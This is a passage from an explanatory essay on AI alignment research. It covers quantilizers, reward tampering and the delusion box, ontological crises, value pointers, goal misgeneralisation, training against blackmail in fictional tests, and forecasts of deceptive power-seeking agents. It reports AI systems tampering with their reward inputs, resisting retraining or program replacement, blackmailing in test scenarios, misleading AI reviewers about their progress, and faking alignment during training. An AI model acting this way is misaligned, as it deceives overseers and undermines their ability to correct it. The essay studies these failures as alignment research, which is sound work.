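Designers could also keep an imperfect objective and have the system optimise for it less strongly. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents Jessica Taylor's design for an agent called a quantilizer. The agent starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution and picks from that fraction at random. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

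Each action in the top tenth is ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, and every other action has probability zero. The expected cost of side effects that the utility function missed is therefore at most ten times what it would be if the person acted, or 1/q times in general. Suppose the task is to make money on the stock market, and one in a million actions a trader might take would crash the market, at a cost of 10 million.

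| Agent | Chance of a crash | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the trader | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | At most 1 in 100,000 | At most 100 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | At most 1 in 10,000 | At most 1,000 |
| Maximiser, if the crash is the most profitable action | Certain | 10,000,000 |

Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee on hidden costs has higher expected utility. The guarantee has to hold wherever the costs lie, so a method that settles on one action can fail to meet it, because all the cost might be attached to that action. As *When to use quantilization* points out, this rules out the common compromise of maximising a score that includes a bonus for acting as people do.

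A stronger guarantee makes a quantilizer less capable. With q = 0.001, it performs roughly like the best of a thousand human attempts. If people would find a cure for cancer once in a billion attempts, the quantilizer has at most a one-in-a-million chance of choosing that cure. Lowering q to a billionth could make the cure likely, but the guarantee would then allow up to a billion times the human rate of accidents.

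MIRI warns that the guarantee depends strongly on the base distribution and that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they act repeatedly. If the harm comes from a particular sequence of ten decisions, and q is 0.1 each time, that sequence can become ten billion times more likely than under the base distribution. The guarantee also assumes that hidden effects can only be harmful. People may do a great deal of unnoticed good, and a quantilizer could do less of it. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

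#### A little optimisation

Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result about weak optimisation, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from a uniform mixture of the best uninformed policies and shift it towards policies the proxy favours:

new probability of a policy ∝ old probability × exp(λ × its expected proxy value)

Here λ is the optimisation pressure. They show that however few bits the designers can convey, some proxy within that limit gives an expected result better than V₀ at some λ above zero. The starting policies must sometimes differ in true value, or there would be nothing to gain. Their proof uses a proxy made of a small multiple of the true objective plus unrelated noise. When λ is small enough, the noise cancels on average, leaving the effect of the part that reflects the true objective.

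The gain may be tiny. If two policies are truly worth 0.6 and 0.4, start with equal probabilities, and have proxy scores that exactly match their true values, then λ = 1 raises the expected value from 0.50 to 0.51. Goldilocks' Law is an existence theorem, like those about catastrophic proxies. Designers can't be sure that the errors in their own proxy resemble unrelated noise, and they can't work out from the theorem which λ to use.

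Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, want a principled limit on optimisation for this reason. They draw on mathematical results suggesting that the effect of strong optimisation depends mainly on whether extreme errors in the proxy are more common than extreme true values. If they are, as in the exam where luck occasionally adds a huge number of points, harder selection becomes useless and can eventually do harm. Maier and colleagues think this is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for complex preferences can go wrong in many ways. The results cover only certain families of probability distributions, though, and nobody can measure how common extreme errors are without knowing the true objective.

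They therefore argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and suggest either stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or limiting the size of the model. But without knowing where the turning point is, designers can't tell how large a margin they need.

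## Tying the objective to the world rather than to its measurements

Even if the designers knew exactly what people want, they could still fail to tie the objective to it. People want things in the world, such as living forests and healthy children, but a computer only receives sensor readings and builds a model to explain them. The designers have to define the objective in terms of the readings or the model, and either choice can go wrong.

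Suppose a system's job is to fill a vault with diamonds, and a camera monitors the vault. The designers could have the system maximise a signal that rises as the vault looks fuller, a function of everything the system has seen and done, or the number of diamonds in the vault according to the system's own model of the world.

### Signals, histories and models

A history h is the record of a system's actions and observations. All three designs choose the action a with the highest expected score over the histories that might follow it, and they differ only in how they score a history.

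A reward maximiser receives a number r with each observation and adds these numbers up:

Σₕ P(h|a) (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)

The best-known example of a reward maximiser is AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, and gives more weight to those produced by shorter programs. No computer could run it, but it shows how such an agent would behave with unlimited computing power.

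In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed replacing the incoming numbers with a utility function over histories, which the agent applies itself:

Σₕ P(h|a) U(h)

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why this matters, using the example of a box that issues rewards. A system built to get high numbers out of the box gains by breaking into it and making it print them. If the system instead uses the box as it is now to score each plan's expected results, the plan to break in gets a low score. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a reward maximiser works against every safeguard on its reward, and that Dewey's change removes this problem.

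Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, have since extended AIXI to utility functions of this kind. They proved that an optimal policy exists whenever the function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to its value. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a limited number of steps, so the extension also has to cover histories that stop. If we interpret stopping as death, U must also assign a value to a life that ends early.

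Their example has a safe action that pays 1 and a perilous one that pays 2 but ends everything half the time. Each step counts half as much as the one before. Always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. But if U added a bonus of 0.5 to every history that ended, taking the risk would be worth 1.17 and the system would choose it. (Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for the death interpretation, and also work out what follows if the missing probability represents ignorance.)

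Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, attached the objective to the system's model instead:

1. The system looks for the program q that best explains its history, using the rule Hibbard later adopted for learning people's values and giving shorter programs more weight.
2. It uses q to estimate what it can't see. P(z|h,q) is the probability that the hidden states of the world have followed the course z.
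3. It scores the history by what has probably happened in the world:

U(h) = Σ_z P(z|h,q) u(h,z)

Hibbard arrived at this by thinking about his dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote. He was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about the dogs in his mental model, not his observations of them. The designers have to write the utility function u before the system has learned its model, so they supply a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and an algorithm that searches the learned model for a match.

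### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what various agents would do with a "delusion box", a device that lets them rewrite their own observations. The agent gives the box a program, and the box runs it on all sensor data before the agent receives the result.

Suppose the diamond system fills 60% of the vault when it can see what it is doing. If it programs the box to show a full vault, it has to work blind and fills only 40%. With these invented numbers, the designs score the two options as follows:

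| What the score depends on | Box off | Box on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal from the camera | 0.6 | 1 | On |
| Observations alone | 0.6 | 1 | On |
| Observations and actions, with 0 for any use of the box | 0.6 | 0 | Off |
| Diamonds in the learned model | 0.6 | 0.4 | Off |

The reward maximiser doesn't need to be certain that the box exists before trying it. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Trying the box is worth at least P, since the reward is 1 if the box works. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), since the reward in a world without the box is at most 1. The system therefore uses the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is about 71% when r̄ is 0.6.

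Ring and Orseau describe most of their results as arguments, not full proofs. They argue that an agent whose goal depends only on its observations will also use the box, and so will an agent that tries to predict its observations, because it can feed itself a predictable sequence. Of the agents they examined, only one that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself, but that agent does not value diamonds.

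#### Why a function of the history may not be enough

Dewey's design seems to solve the problem Demski and Garrabrant describe, but it fails in the case in the table's second row. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the function that computes a system's reward from tampering with the information that function receives. Dewey's design removes the motive to replace the function, because the system judges plans by its present one. But if that function gives a high score to any history in which the camera shows a full vault, the system can still score well by taping a photograph of a full vault over the lens.

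A history also includes the system's actions, so the function could penalise the taping. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed policy reliably does the job, there is a reward function over histories that gives reward only for following that policy. In their example, an agent moves around a grid and earns reward for diamonds in a goal area, but it can also stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera. Rewarding the agent only if it steps up, steps right and stops would prevent this. But, as they note, anyone who could write such a function could more easily program the steps directly. The 0 in the table's third row protects only against the one form of tampering the designers knew about. They need a function that rewards success however the system achieves it and penalises even tampering they haven't thought of.

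#### Why the model-based agent leaves the box off

Hibbard tested his design in a toy world with three switches that change at every step by a fixed rule, except that one of them goes the wrong way 1% of the time. The system sees two switches and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the position of the third. It can also overwrite what it sees.

While the system watches the real switches, it can always work out the hidden one. If it overwrites its observations, it misses the random slips, and after a hundred steps only about two thirds of its guesses about the hidden switch are right. Its model predicts this decline, so it leaves the observations alone. Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* explains that the utility function has to take actions into account, because otherwise the system can't register that it has blinded itself.

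The result depends on several assumptions. The world has to be partly random, because a system that has learned a fully predictable world no longer needs to observe it and so has no reason to refuse the delusion box. The system's model has to represent the box correctly, and the specification has to match the right part of the model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* illustrates the danger of a bad model with the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Hibbard demonstrated his design with examples but did not prove that a broad class of agents would behave this way.

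#### What a reward maximiser does next

Wireheading is named after experiments in the 1950s in which rats could press a lever to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through an electrode. The rats kept pressing the lever and neglected to eat. A superintelligence that only stimulated itself might be useless but harmless.

Ring and Orseau give a reason to expect worse. Their reward maximiser can set its reward to 1 and still receive accurate information about everything else, so it can go on planning. They suppose that the environment can replace the agent's program with a useless one that earns nothing. In a simplified case, the best reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its own program intact, so people who might take the box away would be a threat to it.

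Everitt and colleagues wrote that the agents of their time mostly couldn't tamper seriously, but agents that cheat on their tasks now can. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, an agent that rewrites a test tampers with the reward function, while one that deceives an automatic scorer, as OpenAI's agents tried to do, may only tamper with that function's inputs. These incidents don't test Hibbard's design, because the agents were language models without an explicit utility function over a world model.

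### When the system changes its concepts

A reward maximiser has one advantage over Hibbard's agent in that its objective keeps its meaning however much the system learns. The reward signal remains a number whatever the system discovers. An objective written in terms of a model can lose its meaning when the system adopts a better model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model.

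Suppose the designers define a diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, and the system's first model of the world consists of atoms. The system then discovers quantum physics and adopts a model whose basic ingredients are fields. The utility function searches those ingredients for carbon atoms and finds none, so every plan scores zero.

If the system still gives the old physics a probability of one in a thousand, it acts as if that theory were true, even though it has rejected it. Suppose plan A would make a million diamonds if the new physics is right and none otherwise, while plan B would make one diamond if the old physics is right and none otherwise. Plan A scores 0 because the utility function can't identify diamonds in the new model. Plan B scores 0.001, so the system chooses it.

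Much smaller changes can also cause trouble. Everitt and colleagues consider a reward function that takes the system's beliefs directly as its input. One version of the model might represent 90% confidence in state 1 and 10% in state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained version represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward is the first number, retraining has reversed what the system works towards, although nothing in the world has changed.

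A system that foresees this has a reason to keep its old model and resist retraining, unless somebody updates the reward function to match. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative system that plans as if its current model would guide all its later actions. Under their assumptions, it has no reason to interfere with retraining, but it also has no reason to prevent a retraining that reverses its objective. Either system needs a reward function that interprets its beliefs correctly. Otherwise, it may find beliefs that score well only because the function misinterprets them.

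#### De Blanc's translation between models

De Blanc proposed translating the objective automatically. His method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model has a table Tˣ for every action x, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a table A, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model's tables are T₀ and A₀, and the new model's are T₁ and A₁.

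1. The method looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a second map φ⁻¹ that goes the other way (it need not be an exact inverse).
2. It compares the models' predictions. Translating a new state into the old model, taking action x there and translating back should give nearly the same result as taking x in the new model. In symbols, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ.
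3. The predicted observations should match as well, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀.
4. It adds up all the mismatches, measured by KL divergence, and searches for the maps that make the total as small as possible.
5. A new state s gets the average utility of the old states it maps to:

U₁(s) = Σ_s′ φ(s′|s) U₀(s′)

De Blanc tried this on a system whose objective is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The system can move left or right and can detect only whether it is at one of the ends. It starts with a model of the corridor that has four squares, then learns that there are five. In the best of ten searches, each new end mapped to the corresponding old end, and the new middle square mapped about half to each of the two old inner squares. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other square got 0, as most people would expect. If the old squares had been worth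 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would have been worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and hopes others will replace it. It is too slow for large models, and it doesn't cover continuous models or cases where the system gets new sensors. The search also found several different solutions, depending on where it started.

Another limitation of the criterion is that it matches states only by what they predict. Suppose the old model distinguished a person who feels pain from an imitation that behaves identically but feels nothing. Nothing in the tables would determine which state in the new model φ should match with the person and which with the imitation, although that difference might matter more than anything else in the objective.

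#### Values that live in everyday concepts

People went through the same revolution in physics and still know what a diamond is. Demski and Garrabrant think this is because everything people value belongs to high-level descriptions of the world, in terms such as tables, chairs and friends, and these descriptions still apply when the theory of physics changes. That suggests writing objectives in high-level terms. But a superintelligence might revise those terms too, or never use them.

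John Wentworth's post *The Pointers Problem* describes human values as a function of latent variables, which are things that people's models of the world include but nobody observes directly. A follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, uses depression as an example. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. A system might understand every symptom and how they interact, but have no variable for depression. If people ask it to get rid of depression, it shouldn't just convince them that depression is gone. It also shouldn't use their cruder model, because then it would treat patients less well than it could.

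Wentworth suggests translating between the two models, much as de Blanc does. The follow-up objects that there may be no good translation, and that a system should then fail gracefully instead of acting on the least bad one. It proposes that the system use models that, by people's own standards, track what they care about. A patient might trust a brilliant psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed she is more than her own, because she trusts him to be right about her condition even if he disagrees with her. The proposal therefore relies on people's ability to judge which models deserve this trust, which becomes harder as the models differ more from their own.

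Sometimes people don't know how their values should carry over when they learn that something they believed is false. In another of the follow-up's examples, almost everyone in a society thinks they should be honest, work hard and not murder relatives because their ancestors' ghosts want them to. When they learn that ghosts don't exist, they might keep these values and drop the explanation, keep only pleasures that never depended on ghosts, or try to work out what they would have valued anyway. A system could predict which they would do, but they might not trust their own reaction. No map between the old and new models of the world can settle this, because the old values don't determine the answer.

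### Referring to values without making them a target

Designers could define the objective indirectly, as whatever certain people value, but Demski and Garrabrant warn that "anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked". A system gains by seizing a reward button if its objective refers to the button, and it may gain by changing people if its objective refers to what they value. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the system gives everyone a drug that makes them care only about taking the drug, so its objective becomes very easy to satisfy. They want what they call stable pointers to value, which refer to values the system doesn't yet know without rewarding it for altering where those values are recorded.

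Dewey's design doesn't provide this by itself. It can learn a utility function by giving each candidate U a probability that depends on the history:

Σₕ P(h|a) Σ_U P(U|h) U(h)

The system's actions help determine h, so they can also affect which U looks most probable. Suppose the system has to find out whether people want rocks or diamonds, and could collect a hundred rocks but only five diamonds. If each rock or diamond is worth 1, the system has a reason to steer people into asking for rocks. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when some types of agents have this motive, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

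The pointer also has to pick out the right people. Demski and Garrabrant note that a merely decent recogniser of humans could lead back to wireheading, as Yudkowsky feared with Hibbard's smiling faces.

One possible remedy is to change where the feedback comes from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns how good a situation is from the reward it gets there, so if a room has a broken sensor that always reads 1, the system learns that the room is good. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a design by Everitt and others in which the system can also learn about the room from feedback it gets elsewhere, such as from a person who reads a description of it. The system can then learn correct values even if some of the feedback is corrupt. The person giving the feedback still has to understand what she is judging, which is difficult when the system is much more capable than she is.

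Another remedy is to define the objective in terms of something that the system's actions can't affect. Hibbard partly does this by having today's people rate future worlds. Everitt and colleagues describe a more general version, in which the objective is the reward function that people would have ended up with if the system had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as doing nothing. Drugging people doesn't change what they would have wanted if the system had left them alone, so the system gains nothing by drugging them.

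To use this objective, the system needs a causal model of how people form their wishes that is accurate for the imagined case as well as the real one. The system may also ignore people when they change their minds for good reasons. Suppose it discovers that a popular food is poisonous and tells everyone, and they ask it to stop producing the food. They would not have asked if the system had done nothing, so under a strict reading of the objective, it would keep producing the food.

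## Whether training makes a system pursue the specified objective

Dewey's and Hibbard's designs have a definite place for the objective. The designers write a utility function, or a procedure for learning one, and the rest of the program maximises it. The systems that AI companies actually build have no such place. A large language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and its developers set the weights by training, usually in four overlapping stages:

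1. The network reads an enormous amount of text and predicts each next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). If it gave a probability of q to the word that came next, its loss is −log q, and the training program nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the loss.
2. Developers train the network on examples of good conversations, and on scores from a model that has learned which answers people prefer.
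3. Some developers also write down principles. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes how Claude should act and why, and the company uses it to produce training examples.
4. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and an automatic grader rewards it if, say, the repaired program passes its tests.

When training uses a reward, the change in the weights θ is roughly

Δθ = η (r − b) ∇ log π(y)

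Here y is the model's answer, r is the reward for that answer, b is the average reward for answers to the same question, and π(y) is the probability the model gave to y. The symbol ∇ marks the direction to move the weights to make y more likely, and η is a small step size. The update makes answers that score above average more likely and the rest less likely.

The reward function enters this formula only as the number r. The function is part of the training program, and the finished model runs without it. Training produces whatever weights tended to give high-scoring answers. If two different tendencies would have produced the same answers throughout training, they would have earned the same rewards, so r could not steer training towards the one the designers intended.

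Anyone hoping to steer a superintelligence built this way would need a good objective to train on and some reason to think that training will make the system pursue it.

### Whether language models already supply the objective

Yudkowsky used to illustrate the difficulty of writing objectives with a wish-granting machine. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the machine throws her out of the building. The man also wanted her to be unhurt, along with many other things he didn't think to mention.

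Today's language models rarely misunderstand people in this way. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that researchers at MIRI should therefore consider alignment somewhat easier than they once did. He said they had claimed that it would be hard to specify a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and separately hard to make an AI care about maximising that function. He thought GPT-4, then the leading model, was close to overturning the first claim. He did not say they had expected AI to fail to understand human values.

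Barnett's argument depends on the difference between understanding human values and supplying a usable value function. A system that understands what people value might lie about it or keep silent, and then nobody could use its understanding as an objective. GPT-4 gave mostly sensible answers when asked whether an outcome was good or bad. Barnett expected designers would soon be able to describe any outcome to such a model and use its answer as the "human value function". As late as 2017, an article on Arbital stated that every formal proposal for obtaining such a function had been rejected immediately.

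Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. He said the complexity of human values matters because designers have to get all of it into the system's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the system's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't foreseen such good language skills so early, but said that a wish-granting machine that was excellent at conversation would still need the right goals.

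Barnett protested that this answered a claim he hadn't made. A reader then summarized the disagreement in a way Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. In that summary, Yudkowsky thinks human values are a small target that training is unlikely to hit by chance, while Barnett thinks the target can now be described very briefly as "call GPT and ask it what's good". Someone objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves anything. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, whereas a language model inside the system could share the system's whole picture of the world.

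A more technical reply accepts that better models make human values easier to point to, but observes that they make every other goal easier to point to as well. Suppose training favours simple goals and halves a goal's chances for each extra bit needed to specify it. A crude model of the world might need 1,000 bits for "what people value" and 990 for some unwanted goal that earns the same reward. A much better model might need only 30 and 20. Both descriptions have become far shorter, but the unwanted goal is still 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as likely. (The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.)

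Barnett seems right that designers no longer have to write a description of human values from nothing. Older arguments based on the length of such a description are now somewhat weaker. But he proposed using the model's evaluations as a maximiser's objective function, which demands much more of the model than answering people's questions does.

#### A judge under pressure

Suppose a model judges plans correctly except for one in 10,000, a terrible plan that it rates as superb. Someone who asks about a hundred ordinary plans has a 1% chance of encountering one. A planner that searches a million plans and carries out the highest-rated one will find about a hundred of these terrible plans, all at or near the top of its list. Barnett's standard, "about as good as humans", measures the model's average performance, but the planner's choice depends on the model's worst errors.

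Something like this already happens when AI systems review each other's work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 essay based mainly on one researcher's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, reports that the models' write-ups sometimes convinced an AI reviewer that they had accomplished something when they hadn't. Occasionally this happened even when the researcher had told the reviewer to look for that kind of cheating. Reviewers' ratings could correlate surprisingly poorly with actual progress, partly because the runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. This happened even though the models weren't searching through a million plans and the reviewers were about as capable as the systems they reviewed.

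The judge could become more capable along with the planner. If they are the same network, the judge at least has all the planner's information. But they will tend to share blind spots, and a network that has learned to produce convincing descriptions as planner may be misled by them as judge.

### How well models predict particular people

Barnett's argument requires only a model of ordinary human judgement, but Christiano's simulated person and Hibbard's raters require predictions about particular people. Researchers have begun to measure how accurate those predictions can be.

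In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur by further training an open language model with 70 billion weights on records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. They then tested it on participants whose data they had held back. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted these people's choices better than the models psychologists had designed for the individual tasks. The probability assigned to the choice a person actually made averaged about 64% for Centaur and about 57% for the specialised models (geometric means). Centaur still predicted well when the experimenters changed a task's cover story or added an option.

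Critics soon found that Centaur sometimes behaves nothing like a person. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol, and his colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people manage about seven. A model can therefore predict people's choices well in experiments like those it was trained on without working as people do. This matters if designers want to use it to predict choices in futures that no experiment resembles.

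For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. They then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer a long social survey as that person would. It matched about 69% of the person's answers. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only 81% of their own answers, so the researchers put the model's accuracy at 85% of the achievable maximum. Models given only a person's demographic details reached about 71% on the same measure. Predictions of how people would play economic games were noticeably less accurate than those of their survey answers.

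That is impressive for two hours of conversation. But people contradicted nearly a fifth of their own answers within two weeks, and the researchers could only count those reversals as noise. This is a difficulty for any objective built on such predictions. Neither project tested what people would say after long reflection.

### Learning a different goal from the same rewards

The second requirement is that training makes the system pursue the specified objective. A classic example of failure comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand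 end.

The reward function correctly rewarded the system only for getting the coin. But running to the right had earned the same reward in every training level, and training happened to produce a system that pursued that goal instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers didn't intend. Putting the coin somewhere else in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The researchers could do this because they knew which two goals they had to tell apart, but designers of a far more general system would have to guess which goals to distinguish.

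#### Near-copies, advice and stories

Language models start such training with a great deal of knowledge about what people want, so they might learn the intended goal more readily than the CoinRun agent did. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most informative comparison of methods so far.

Anthropic had tested models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, and some models blackmailed him. To study this kind of failure, Kutasov and colleagues gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, different kinds of extra training and averaged its results on three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing somebody for a crime.

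| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, with the AI behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with the AI also explaining its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on about ten thousand examples of an AI resisting almost the same temptation as in the test made surprisingly little difference. Examples that also gave good reasons for resisting worked much better. The most efficient training used conversations that least resembled the test, in which a user is tempted to break a rule or get around some oversight and the AI only gives advice.

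Training on near-copies was inefficient. Worse, it lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which made the test a less reliable warning of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best on the audits. Anthropic had used near-copies to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

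The quality of the examples mattered a lot. Claude wrote the advice conversations itself, then revised each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this revision, the misbehaviour rate went back up to 19%. They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on invented stories in which AIs behave admirably. Few of these were related to blackmail, but a large, well-made set reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

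Their explanation is that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from ordinary text. It treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story, and in many such stories the AI turns on people. As evidence, they cite a version of the test in which the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude, and the model misbehaved considerably more. Training on good documents and stories changes what the model falls back on.

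#### How far the training carries

Lindsey, at the same company, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Lindsey was describing what tends to happen, while Kutasov and colleagues had to search through many versions of their data to find training that carries over surprisingly far.

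An attempt to replicate related work by OpenAI had similarly mixed results. OpenAI had reported that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction improved its behaviour on various other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one small open model, using about 51,000 attempts at invented scenarios. The trained model also held up better when they prompted it to play a hostile character. The effect was much weaker on the other models they tried. They suspect that their data wasn't good enough to teach those models much, and that the newer ones had less room to improve.

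It is also unclear how well the benefits of good training survive later training. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, they lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that stage also rewarded harmless behaviour. Anthropic's AI agents devised ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, but the company acknowledged in August 2026 that it hadn't tested whether the gains persist after extensive training on other tasks. Developers most need to know about that case, because training on tasks made OpenAI's o3 much more likely to follow its grader against its developers' wishes. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

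Developers can also see less of what a model has learned than they could before. Much of the evidence about models' motives comes from the reasoning they write before answering. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less revealing than that of earlier models. His team is therefore putting more effort into methods for inspecting a model's internal activity directly.

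### Hubinger's forecast and its critics

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks current models are pretty well aligned but is still very worried about later ones. His *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) gives two reasons why success so far is weak evidence about later models. First, researchers can still read what a model did and tell whether it was bad, which may stop being true once models are smarter than the researchers. Second, the misaligned behaviour found so far has been easy to spot, because the models wrote down their bad reasons or did something as dramatic as blackmail. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, his colleague Jan Leike calls this doing alignment "on easy mode".

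At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger had put probabilities on three ways in which training might produce a catastrophically misaligned system.

He gave a 5–10% chance that learning to predict text would by itself create a dangerous agent, and by late 2025 had lowered this to 1–5%. Models trained only on prediction had remained predictors as they got larger. One reader objected that anybody can ask a predictor what an intelligent agent would do to pursue some goal, and then act on the answer. Another replied that no superintelligence wrote any of the training text, so the model's answer would be closer to science fiction.

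A model trained on human text can imitate many characters, and later training might select a bad one. Hubinger put the probability of this at 10–15%. He expects the problem to get harder as models get stronger. A weak model imitates a superintelligence poorly, so training on difficult tasks doesn't favour that character. A stronger model can imitate one well, and a misaligned superintelligent character could hide its misalignment much better than one taken from a film.

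Hubinger was most worried about training on long tasks, to which he gave 20–25%. Companies will want AI that can, for instance, run a business for years. Success at such tasks requires acquiring resources and influence and staying in operation, so training rewards all of these. Enough of this training may produce a coherent agent with long-term goals of its own. Most such agents would have a reason to behave well during training to keep their goals, and rewarding good results would then no longer correct those goals. Hubinger wrote that developers had hardly begun training of this kind, so the absence of such agents proved little.

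A detailed reply to the essay disputed the last step. It granted that most mathematically possible agents might fake good behaviour, but argued that training starts from a model trained on human writing, in which goodness is a large and well-defined concept, rather than picking from all possible agents. A model taught by a constitution to let people correct its goals will probably do so, even if a textbook maximiser wouldn't. Developers can also remove bad characters early on, check a model's internal activity for signs of deception, and use each trustworthy model to supervise the next.

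Hubinger agreed that this describes current models and called it the main hope for later ones. He answered that if only power-seeking behaviour earns a high reward, then every model that earns a high reward seeks power, no matter how benign the starting model was.

Hubinger had said that choosing between the extrapolated wishes of Claude 3 Opus and those of a typical human would be a close call. Another critic thought this was already far too generous. The critic estimated that the model had come at most one millionth of the way to that point, because the network plays a kind character and may itself prefer something quite different. If so, good behaviour in tests is almost no evidence of what the network prefers. But the same reasoning would discount any good behaviour, so it needs support from another kind of observation, such as a look inside the network.

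### Whether trained systems are maximisers

Hubinger and his first critic disagree mainly about how much training on long tasks will change what a model learned from human text. The formula Marklund and colleagues used for weak optimisation helps to clarify this disagreement. When developers train a model on rewards, they often penalise it for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If training with that penalty achieves the best possible result, each plan's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(λ × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, where λ is larger when the penalty is smaller.

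Suppose a model would seize control of a company's accounts once in a million attempts at some task, and doing so earns 3 points more than anything else it might do. If λ is 1, training multiplies the odds by about 20, to one in 50,000. If λ is 5, it multiplies them by about 3.3 million, and the model seizes the accounts about 77% of the time. The human text protects people in the first case and not in the second. As λ grows without limit, the model becomes a maximiser of the reward. (Real training only approximates the formula. It may never try so rare a plan, in which case the reward can't reinforce it.)

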